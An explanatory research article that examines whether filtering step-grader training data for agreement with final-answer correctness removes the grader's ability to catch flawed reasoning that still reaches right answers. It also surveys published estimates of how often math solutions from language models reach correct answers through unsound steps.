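# Do step-level graders lose their independent information when they are filtered for agreement with final answers?

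## What do process and outcome graders measure?

Language models solve mathematical problems by writing out a series of steps that ends in an answer. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, verifier or grader, to score these solutions. They use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, or as the reward when they train the first model further. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model, or step grader, scores each step.

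Process and outcome graders can disagree because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer. An outcome reward model should score such a solution high and a step grader should score it low. Catching these solutions is the main advantage of a step grader over an answer key. But labels for individual steps are expensive and often unreliable, so developers tend to clean their training data by keeping only the cases where a grader's judgment agrees with another signal. If that signal is the correctness of the final answer, the cleaning may remove the flawed solutions with correct answers that step graders are meant to catch. The question is whether graders trained on the remaining data still check steps or only predict answers.

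### One solution, three scores

Take a made-up problem. Ann has 2 bags with 2 apples in each, and she buys 3 more apples. How many does she have? A model writes:

- Step 1: There are 2 bags and 2 apples per bag, so Ann has 2 + 2 = 4 apples.
- Step 2: She buys 3 more, so she has 4 + 3 = 7 apples.

The answer is correct, but step 1 is unsound. Adding the number of bags to the number of apples per bag gives the right total only because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2. With 3 apples in each bag, the same reasoning would give 5 instead of 6.

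Ideal graders would score the solution like this. The last column shows the scores from a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from a partial solution.

| | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | no score yet | 0 | close to 1 |
| After step 2 | 1 | no label (an error came earlier) | 1 |

The value model gives step 1 a high score because the running total, 4, is the true number of apples, and almost any competent continuation will end at 7. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) explain in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward concerns the steps already written, while a value concerns the answer still to come.

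They also proved that outcome labels produce a value model whenever the grader has to score partial solutions. Suppose developers sample many solutions and label every prefix of each one with y = 1 if that solution ended in the correct answer and y = 0 if it did not. When several solutions share a prefix x, the score f(x) that minimizes the total squared error, the sum of (f(x) − y)², is the average of their labels, which is the share of those solutions that ended correctly. The labels depend only on final answers, so the score does not directly measure whether the argument in x is valid.

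The name "process reward model" doesn't reliably show what a model measures. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) warn in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some authors use the term for what is really a value function. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the published models into those that treat a step's reward as the probability of eventual success and those that judge the step itself.

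A step grader also needs a rule for combining its step scores into one score for the whole solution. Common rules are to multiply the scores or take the lowest. Under either rule, a single step scored at 0 gives the whole solution a 0, as happens with the solution to the problem about Ann's apples.

### Where the labels come from

Outcome labels take almost no effort to produce, because a program can compare the final answer with a reference. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions for each training problem in GSM8K, their dataset of grade-school math word problems, and labeled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. They acknowledged that this would label some solutions with flawed reasoning as correct.

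Step labels originally came from people. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. One of their models reached the correct answer, 12 face masks, through the false claim that "there are 2 days in a day". They also found that a grader's training labels may not reveal how it behaves. The grader they trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time. They suspected that the model found it easier to recognize valid steps than to work out the answer, and cautioned that this might not hold outside their domain.

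The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). Labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labels stop at the first wrong step. After an error, it is hard to say what "correct" means, since a later step can follow logically from a false number.

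Lightman and colleagues remark that with this format, process and outcome labels carry the same information about a correct solution, namely that every step is fine. For an incorrect solution, the process labels also show where the mistake is. The equivalence for correct solutions holds only if a correct answer implies correct steps, and Ann's solution is a counterexample. PRM800K probably contains few solutions like Ann's, because its makers deliberately looked for solutions that their current grader rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. Correct solutions make up only 14.2% of the dataset.

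Human labeling on this scale is slow and costly, and developers have two main substitutes. One is the Monte Carlo label, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used in *Math-Shepherd* to train a step grader without human annotation. A model completes the solution N times from a given step (they used N = 8), and a program checks the resulting answers. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise. If all eight completions of Ann's step 1 end at the correct answer, 7, both labels are 1. These labels follow from Wang and colleagues' definition of a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. That is the definition of a value, though they use it to train what they call a process reward model.

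The other substitute is a language model acting as judge, where developers prompt a strong model to read the solution and find the first wrong step. A judge can make its own mistakes, but its label is not computed from the final answer. Judging also takes compute. Duan and colleagues estimate that labeling the data for one prominent 7-billion-parameter grader, using both a judge and Monte Carlo completions, took more than 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) generated tokens.

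Developers filter because automatic labels are noisy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo labels correlate poorly with human ones however many completions developers sample. A common remedy is to require two sources to agree. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of their 860,000 solutions. The overview *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also notes that consensus filtering can make automatic step labels more reliable.

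### How developers test a grader

For years, the standard test of a grader was Best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions to a problem, the grader picks the one it scores highest, and the grader gets credit if that solution's final answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues used this test to show the advantage of process supervision. The solutions their step grader picked had correct final answers on 78.2% of a held-out set of 500 competition problems, well ahead of those picked by their outcome reward model. But the test checks only final answers, so a grader that picked Ann's solution would get full credit.

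No grader can beat a perfect outcome predictor at Best-of-N, because the predictor picks a correct answer whenever the N candidates include one. A strict step grader can do worse. If every candidate with the right answer contains a flaw, the step grader may reject them all and choose one with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that an effective step grader could lose points this way.

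Testing how well a grader judges individual steps requires solutions in which someone has marked any errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 such solutions, written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from four sources of rising difficulty: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly Olympiad-level). A grader must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

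The reference labels come from annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who could see the reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three gave the same verdict. They dropped a solution if no three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions overall during annotation. The remaining solutions may therefore overrepresent errors that experts can agree on.

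The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the grader identifies the exact first error and the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. A grader that accepts every solution gets 100% on the error-free ones and 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is 0.

### The cell where the verdicts differ

Each solution has two labels: A is 1 if the final answer is correct, and S is 1 if the solution is sound, meaning that every step is valid given the problem and the steps before it. Otherwise each label is 0, which gives four kinds of solution. ProcessBench's 3,400 cases fall into these four groups as follows.

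| | Sound (S = 1) | Flawed (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (A = 1) | 1,179: both graders should approve | 521: outcome grader approves, step grader rejects |
| Wrong answer (A = 0) | 0 | 1,700: both graders should reject |

If every step of a solution follows from the problem, the final answer should be right. When all the steps are judged correct but the final answer is marked wrong, that suggests a faulty reference answer or an error that the annotators missed. Zheng and colleagues found such cases in fewer than 1% of solutions and removed them.

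An ideal step grader and an ideal outcome grader would return different overall verdicts only on the 521 solutions that reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. On the rest, their verdicts would match, although the step grader can also locate the error in a solution with a wrong answer. Of the 521, 7 come from GSM8K, 94 from MATH, 161 from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH. The benchmark contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers by design, so these counts do not show how often such solutions occur naturally.

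Uesato and colleagues had already used a "trace error rate" as one of their two main measures. It counts reasoning mistakes only among solutions with correct answers. They restricted it this way because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, but the answer key doesn't catch flawed solutions that reach correct ones.

### Independent information

What matters, then, is what a grader's score says about soundness to someone who already knows whether the answer is right. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, the conditional mutual information. With G for the grader's score:

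I(G; S | A) = H(S | A) − H(S | G, A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about soundness that remains after the answer has been checked. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the grader's score is also known. The difference is the grader's independent information. If it is zero, the score doesn't reduce uncertainty about soundness once the answer has been checked.

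A grader can track soundness closely and still have no independent information. For example, a grader that simply outputs A, whether the final answer is correct, matches soundness in 2,879 of the 3,400 ProcessBench cases (85%), with a correlation of 0.73. But its score adds nothing once A is known. All 521 of its mistakes are solutions that reach a correct answer through unsound steps, which are the cases a step grader is needed to catch.

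By the same counts, the uncertainty about whether a ProcessBench solution is sound is about 0.93 bits before anyone checks the final answer. Checking the answer removes 0.49 bits, leaving 0.44, which is the most information any step grader could add about whether the solution is sound. All of the remaining uncertainty concerns solutions with right answers, because the wrong-answer solutions are all flawed.

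Even ProcessBench's F1 does not isolate this quantity. Suppose a grader approves every solution with a right answer and finds the exact first error in every solution with a wrong one. Its overall verdict would be the same as A, yet its F1, averaged over the four sources as the benchmark prescribes, would be about 89. The best model that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9. A grader can therefore have a high average and still fail on all 521 right-answer solutions that contain an error, so a serious test has to report those separately.

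Independent information above zero does not prove that a grader reads the steps. Flawed solutions with right answers are concentrated among harder problems, so a grader could gain a little independent information (about 0.05 bits on ProcessBench) by recognizing which of the four sources a problem came from and giving lower scores to solutions from the harder sources. Without reading the steps, it would be much harder for a grader to name the exact wrong step in a solution whose answer is correct.

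## What does filtering for agreement remove from the training data?

A developer who wants a better step grader without paying for more human labels can filter by verdict. The developer runs the current grader on a large batch of solutions and turns its step labels into one verdict per solution, "flawed" if it flagged any step and "sound" if it flagged none. A program checks the final answers, and the developer trains the next grader only on the solutions where the verdict matched the answer check. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes one use of this method, training a grader on written critiques and keeping only those whose verdict on the solution was accurate.

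The effect on the labels follows from the rule, before anyone runs an experiment. Write V for the overall verdict, with V = 1 for "sound" and V = 0 for "flawed". The filter keeps a solution only if V = A. In the kept data, anyone who knows A therefore knows V already, and V can't reduce their uncertainty about soundness any further:

I(V; S | A) = H(S | A) − H(S | V, A) = H(S | A) − H(S | A) = 0

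Even if the original grader were perfect, filtering would leave a dataset in which every right answer is labeled "sound" and every wrong answer is labeled "flawed".

After filtering, the step labels still contain information that the answer check doesn't. When a solution with a wrong answer survives the filter, its labels mark the first mistaken step, so the kept data can still teach a grader what mistakes look like. But every labeled mistake now comes from a solution that ended in a wrong answer. The surviving solutions with right answers have only positive step labels, because a single flag would have made the verdict "flawed" and the filter would have dropped the solution.

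(A looser rule lets a few more flags through. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested a filter that compares only the label on the last step with the answer check. Under that rule a flag in the middle of a right-answer solution survives if the grader went on to approve the last step.)

A matching verdict also doesn't guarantee that the grader flagged the correct step. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons given by language-model judges with those given by human experts. In one case, two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred the same advertising copy as the experts. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none. A filter that checks only verdicts would keep both critiques.

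### A thousand solutions

In an invented example of how much the filter removes, 600 of 1,000 solutions have right answers, and 120 of those contain a flaw. The other 400 have wrong answers and are all flawed. The grader flags 50% of the flawed solutions with right answers, 5% of the sound ones, and 80% of the solutions with wrong answers.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Grader's verdict | Solutions | Filter by verdict |
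|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Sound | 456 | keeps |
| Right | Sound | Flawed | 24 | discards |
| Right | Flawed | Flawed | 60 | discards |
| Right | Flawed | Sound | 60 | keeps, with a false label |
| Wrong | Flawed | Flawed | 320 | keeps |
| Wrong | Flawed | Sound | 80 | discards |

The filter keeps 836 solutions and discards 164. Most of the discards are grader mistakes, with 24 false alarms and 80 misses. The other 60 are all the flawed solutions with right answers that the grader caught. The 60 such solutions that it missed stay in the data, labeled sound.

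A developer who measured only the accuracy of the labels would be pleased. Before filtering, 16.4% of the verdicts are wrong about soundness, and afterwards 7.2% are. Even the share of flawed solutions among the right answers falls, from 20% to 11.6%, since the filter threw out the ones the grader had caught. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts this kind of effect as a benefit. Its outcome data come from a set that had already been through ranking and filtering by a reward model, which, it notes, helps reduce the number of right answers with unresolved reasoning errors. (It still doesn't assume that a right answer means valid steps, and it applies the outcome label only to the final state of a solution.)

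The loss is only in the independent information. Before filtering, someone who knows a solution's final answer still has about 0.43 bits of uncertainty about whether the solution is sound, and the grader's verdict removes about 0.09 bits of that. After filtering, the verdict removes none of the uncertainty that the answer leaves.

The invented rates are fairly close to real ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter grader on ProcessBench solutions with right answers but flawed steps, it found the error in 53.9% of them, averaged over the four sources. It wrongly rejected 3.6% of the error-free GSM8K solutions and 17% of the error-free Omni-MATH ones. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Claude to check solutions from one 7-billion-parameter math model, and estimated that about 26% of those with right answers contained a flaw, a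 little above the 20% assumed here.

### Two graders that fit the same data

What would a new grader learn from the 836 kept solutions? Consider two extremes.

An answer-based grader determines only whether the final answer is right. It learns to label a solution sound if its answer is right and flawed if its answer is wrong, which matches all 836 overall labels. On new data, it approves every solution with a right answer, including Ann's 7 apples.

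A step-based grader looks for mistakes in the steps and ignores the answer. Of the 380 kept solutions that contain a mistake, 320 are labeled "flawed", so the grader learns that a solution with a mistake has about an 84% chance of being labeled "flawed". Because it doesn't use the answers, it treats the labels on the other 60, which had right answers, as noise. It will probably flag a new solution that has a mistake and a right answer.

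The same data can therefore produce a grader that catches most right answers with wrong reasons, or one that catches none. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Which predictor it returns can depend on choices as arbitrary as the random seed. The paper contrasts this with structural failure, where the best-scoring predictor has to use a misleading cue.

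The example has some of both. If the original grader had caught all 120 flawed right-answer solutions, the filter would have removed them, leaving only right answers with sound steps. Both new graders would then fit the labels perfectly, which would be pure underspecification. But the original grader missed 60, and their labels conflict with a correct reading of the steps. Even if the step-based grader judges every step correctly, it gets 7.2% of the training verdicts "wrong", while the answer-based grader gets none wrong. The original grader's misses therefore make training favour grading by the answer.

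How hard they push depends on how easily the new grader can tell whether an answer is right. Graders usually see the problem and the solution but no reference answer, so they have to judge the answer for themselves. If a grader misjudges more than 7.2% of the answers, then perfect step reading fits the labels better after all. On easy problems a strong model will clear that bar comfortably. On Olympiad problems it may not, and checking the steps may be the easier way to predict the label. (Uesato and colleagues suspected as much of their outcome-trained grader.)

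Research on spurious features, meaning cues that go along with the label in training but not in general, gives some reason to worry about the easy problems. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a small two-layer network can learn the spurious feature quickly and hardly learn the real one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that learning a spurious feature weakens the training signal for the real one, and that the spurious feature persists even after the network learns the real one. In such studies, the training data often contain a minority of cases where the cue and the label disagree, and the network eventually learns from these cases not to rely on the cue. A filter by verdict removes that minority completely, so no kept solution penalizes a grader for relying on the final answer. Still, these results are about small networks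 and simple features, and it isn't obvious that "the answer is right" is a simpler feature of a math solution than "this step is wrong".

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They trained graders on final-answer labels alone, without even the error locations that survive a verdict filter. Their grader gives an error probability after each step, and a pooling rule combines these into one prediction for the whole solution, which training compares with the label. They first used the highest error probability as the prediction. The grader soon became an outcome reward model, giving error probabilities near zero at every step except the last, where they rose sharply. This makes sense because the grader has seen the whole solution by the last step, so an accurate score there is enough to predict the label and the earlier scores don't matter.

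Jia and colleagues then replaced the maximum with a weighted average that gives every step some weight, and more to steps with higher error probabilities. With the same solutions, labels and base model, the new grader located errors with an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, ahead of the other outcome-supervised methods they compared. That score is still modest, and F1 doesn't separately measure how well the grader finds flaws in solutions with right answers. But the pooling rule made the difference, which shows that a grader trained on labels equal to A doesn't have to become an answer predictor.

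The example also understates how much filtering can harm a step-based grader, because the grader in it treated all mistakes as alike. Real mistakes differ in how often they change the final answer. Ann's mistake gives a wrong answer with most other numbers, so flags on it survive the filter in those cases, and the new grader can learn from them to flag it in Ann's solution too. Other mistakes, such as a false remark that the solution doesn't use later, almost never change the answer. Nearly all the surviving examples of those are labelled "sound", so even a grader that checks every step could learn to accept them.

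The 60 falsely labeled solutions make up 11.6% of the kept right answers, and the evidence on how much harm they do is mixed. Jia and colleagues tested similar proportions on data derived from human step labels, replacing between 5% and 20% of the error-free solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct". The average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0 at the highest level. But they selected the replacements only for containing errors, whereas the 60 in the example also reached right answers, and a grader had passed them. Their labels are therefore wrong in a consistent way that a new grader can learn. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) found that, on three question-answering datasets, graders trained on right answers with invalid reasoning tended to select solutions with similarly faulty reasoning.

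### When the filter helps

Filtering is still reasonable, because graders make mistakes and a new grader trained on unfiltered verdicts would learn to copy them. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains judges of image-and-text answers on their own output. It keeps a judge's reasoning only when the verdict was right, so that the judge can learn from itself "without amplifying mistakes".

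Filtering training data for agreement is much older than language models. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, trained several classifiers on parts of a dataset, used them to spot suspicious labels in the rest, and dropped those examples before training the final classifier. In one experiment on classifying land cover from satellite data, they corrupted about 14% of the training labels. Filtering by majority vote then raised a nearest-neighbor classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 85.0%. Across their five datasets, filtering helped at noise levels of up to 30%.

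The filter discards all of the grader's vetoes, which are the right-answer solutions it flagged. Whether filtering helps a step grader depends largely on how many of these vetoes were false alarms. If most were, the developer has lost little. In the example, the grader makes 60 true catches among right answers regardless of its false-alarm rate on the 480 sound solutions, so that rate alone determines whether most vetoes are false alarms.

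| False-alarm rate | False alarms discarded | True catches discarded | False labels on right answers, before | False labels on right answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 24 | 60 | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| 12.5% | 60 | 60 | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 120 | 60 | 30.0% | 14.3% |

The break-even point is a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Below it, a vetoed solution is more likely to be flawed than sound, so the grader's label is a better guess than the answer key's. Above it the answer key is the better guess, and dropping the vetoes is defensible. (If missing a flaw costs more than raising a false alarm, the vetoes are worth keeping for longer.)

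The labels on right answers become more accurate well before that point. At a 5% false-alarm rate, discarding the vetoes lowers the share of false labels from 14.0% to 11.6%, even though 71% of the vetoes are correct. Discarding them raises the average accuracy because 71% is below the 86% average for all the grader's labels on right answers. More accurate labels are therefore weak evidence that a filter did no damage.

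The break-even point also depends on how common flawed right answers are. If a fraction q of right answers are flawed and the grader catches a fraction d of those, most vetoes are mistakes once the false-alarm rate exceeds d × q / (1 − q). On easy problems, where perhaps 2% of right answers are flawed, a grader that catches half of them breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Few graders have a rate that low. So filtering by verdict makes good sense on grade-school problems but much less on Olympiad problems, where flawed right answers are more common.

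Brodley and Friedl recognized that their filter might discard exceptions to a general rule, because an exception can look just like a labeling error. They hoped that at least one of several different classifiers would learn a given exception and so prevent its removal. The answer check has no such safeguard, because it relies only on the general rule that right answers come from sound reasoning, and it misjudges every right answer reached through unsound reasoning.

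### Agreement on the wrong step

Filtering by error location instead requires two sources to name the same first wrong step, or both to report that there is none. The second source might be a human annotator or another language model. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) describes a version that keeps a step only if several language models all agree on where the error is.

Applied to the 1,000 solutions with accurate human step labels as the second source, this filter again drops the 24 false alarms and the 80 missed wrong-answer solutions. But it now keeps the 60 true catches among right answers, as long as the grader flagged the right step, and drops the 60 misses. By coincidence, the total is again at most 836. Every label is now correct, and 60 of the right answers have the label "flawed". A grader that judges steps by the final answer would get those 60 wrong, so training can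 penalize it for doing so. When Khalifa and colleagues tried both kinds of filter on real critiques, matching human step labels left about half as much data as matching final answers but produced a clearly better grader.

The benefit depends on whether the second source can detect flaws in solutions that reach the right answer, and Monte Carlo labels mostly can't. A hard label marks a step as wrong only if all eight completions from it fail. If each completion has chance v of reaching the right answer, the chance of this is (1 − v)⁸. That is below 6% for a flawed step with v = 0.3, and practically zero for Ann's first step. So when a judge correctly flags Ann's step, the Monte Carlo label doesn't, and the filter drops the solution. With Monte Carlo labels as the second source, a location filter treats solutions with right answers much as a verdict filter does, although it still checks the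 position of the error in solutions with wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues used this combination of a judge and Monte Carlo labels to train the 7-billion-parameter grader that found 53.9% of the flaws in right-answer solutions. Its training data probably contained few correctly labeled examples of such flaws. The grader must have learned to detect mistakes mostly from wrong-answer solutions, or before this training began, and then applied what it learned to right-answer solutions, as the step-based grader does in the example.

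Developers of step graders often use "consensus filtering" to mean dropping a case as soon as one source disagrees. But Brodley and Friedl's consensus filter drops a case only if every classifier rejects its label, so it keeps more good data and more bad data than the step-grader version.

### Graders that see only part of a solution

So far the new grader has had access to the final answer, but many step graders don't have it for most of a solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that a grader built on an ordinary language model computes each step's score from the problem and the text up to that point. When it scores Ann's first step, that text doesn't yet include the 7. The final answer is available only at the last step, which is also where Jia and colleagues' first grader put all its high scores.

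Such a grader can't use the final answer as a cue for its earlier scores. The filter can still change what it learns, because it decides which labels survive according to how the solutions ended. Take a group of similar steps. Let p be the share that the original grader flags, and v the share of solutions that go on to reach the right answer. Suppose for simplicity that the grader approves all the other steps, so the verdict rests on this one. A flag survives only if the solution ends in a wrong answer, which leaves p(1 − v) of the group. An approval survives only if the solution ends in a right one, which leaves (1 − p)v. In the kept data, then,

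odds of a flag = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

The filter multiplies the odds that the grader flags a step by the odds that the solution ends in a wrong answer. Suppose the grader flags 90% of mistakes like Ann's, and 95% of the solutions containing them still reach the right answer. After filtering, only 32% of the surviving examples are flagged. For sound steps on hard problems, filtering raises the flagged share. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of these steps and only 20% of the solutions succeed, the share rises to 17%. When the grader is equally likely to flag a step or not (p = 0.5), the flagged share after filtering is 1 − v, the probability of a wrong final answer.

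That last case is a value model that predicts the chance of failure instead of success. A grader trained on these labels can drift towards it without seeing the final answer, just by learning which kinds of steps tend to come before wrong answers. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* explicitly adopts the value model's target. A developer who filters by verdict may move towards that target unintentionally. If the new grader reproduces the filtered labels, a second round of filtering applies the same factor again.

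## How often do right answers rest on wrong reasoning?

A filter that keeps only the step-level grades that agree with the final answer can discard many correctly flagged errors only if many right answers rest on wrong reasoning. Estimates of the share of right answers that do range from about 3% to more than half, and one study of competition problems found almost none. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the problems, the models and how strictly the reasoning was judged.

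### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues reported that reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the two numbers come from different models. The 14.0% comes from earlier work that prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few worked examples. The 3.4% comes from a 70-billion-parameter model that Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model that had learned only from final answers. That reward model also picked the best of 96 attempts at test time.

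Comparisons within the 70-billion-parameter model are fairer. When training rewarded only right final answers, 19.8% of the right-answer solutions contained an error. When the model was trained to imitate human-written solutions, 11.4% did, though the two versions got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). Using a reward model to choose among the second version's attempts cut the 11.4% to 4.4% if the reward model was trained on final answers and to 3.5% if it was trained on step labels.

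Each of these rates comes from 200 solutions with right answers. Raters looked for a "major mistake", meaning a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They often disagreed. For the 19.8% figure, which is an average across raters, two raters agreed on an error in only 7.9% of the solutions, while at least one saw an error in 31.7%.

Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics might be a favorable case, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. That is mostly true of grade-school problems.

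### Competition problems

Solutions with right answers contain flawed reasoning much more often on harder problems. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found flaws in 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. All twelve models that wrote the solutions had higher rates on harder problems, and none was much worse than the rest.

ProcessBench mixes solutions from many models, so its rates may not match those of any single model. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and manually checked a random selection of those with right answers. The share with flawed reasoning again rose with problem difficulty.

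Ye and colleagues' 26% estimate comes from about 2,000 solutions by a related model, judged by Claude. One of their examples asks for the minimum number of weighings to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are unsupported, although the final answer of 2 is correct.

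Stronger models have the same problem when the questions are hard enough. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for right answers, on 146 competition problems in *Right Is Not Enough*. Mathematics graduate students judged 59 of the 117 solutions with right answers to be unsound. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 solutions with right answers was sound.

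In the most detailed study, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model to get right answers and another to satisfy a grading rubric written for each problem. Human annotators checked 859 right-answer solutions from the two versions and found flaws in 304 (35%). The answer-trained version was only a little worse, with flaws in 38% of its checked solutions, compared with 33% for the rubric-trained version.

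| Study | Who wrote the solutions | Who judged them | What counted as a flaw | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Versions of a 70B model | Human raters | A false statement, or a step the solver would have to undo | GSM8K 3.4–19.8%, depending on training and selection |
| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve open models | At least three agreeing experts | Errors in calculation, logic or concepts, or missing justification | GSM8K 3.5%, MATH 18.8%, OlympiadBench 32.2%, Omni-MATH 51.8% |
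| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | Flawed reasoning, in Claude's judgment | 26.3% |
| Mang and colleagues | Two versions of a 4B model | Doctoral students | Six types, including unchecked conditions and unproved patterns | MATH 13.9%, AIME 40.8%, AMC 45.3%, OlympiadBench 52.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Mathematics graduate students | Any invalid step, logical gap or unjustified conclusion | 50.4% |

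(AIME and AMC are American competitions. The AIME is the harder of the two, but its rate here rests on only 71 solutions.)

### What the flaws look like

Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws in the answer-trained version's solutions into six types. Four annotators worked from a list drafted by a language model and added types for flaws the list missed.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0, and x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
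| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the problem needs | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for \|x\| | 15 |

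Ann's 2 + 2 apples would count as a numerical coincidence. Neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors, which together make up 49 of the 131 flaws, are closer to the mistakes that rarely change an answer. Filtering by verdict can train a new grader to accept such mistakes.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a human evaluation of models on 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, found that models tend to commit different fallacies on different kinds of problem.

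To investigate how the model reached correct answers despite miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made it answer immediately, with no working, and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized some answers in training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

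### Why one study found almost none

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with reference solutions. The rate of right answers with invalid reasoning was "extremely low" for every model they tested.

They then tested models as judges that read two responses to a request, write a critique and pick the better response. Here the "right answer" is the response that people preferred, and the reasoning is the critique. Among correct picks, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. (These rates may be somewhat high. A critique passed only if it resembled a human critique of the same pair, so a good reason that the human didn't mention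 could count against it.)

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. A judge that picks at random between two responses is right half the time, while a random guess at an open-ended math problem is almost always wrong. This surely explains part of the contrast, but it can't explain the high rates on Olympiad problems, whose answers include formulas, functions and intervals, which are hard to guess.

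The rest of the explanation starts from a formula in Ye and colleagues, which splits a model's success rate into a sound part and a lucky part. Let s be the share of all its solutions that are sound, and g the chance that a flawed solution reaches the right answer anyway. If sound solutions always end correctly, the success rate is s + g(1 − s), and the flawed share of right answers is

q = g(1 − s) / (s + g(1 − s))

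A small g therefore doesn't guarantee a small q. Some invented values show how the two interact:

| | Flawed solutions succeed 10% of the time | Flawed solutions succeed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of solutions are sound | q = 1.1% | q = 5.3% |
| 10% of solutions are sound | q = 47.4% | q = 81.8% |

When a model rarely solves a problem properly, even a few lucky successes make up a large part of its right answers. Lucky successes are also more common than random guessing among the possible answers would produce, because models remember answers, spot patterns in small cases and assume convenient symmetry.

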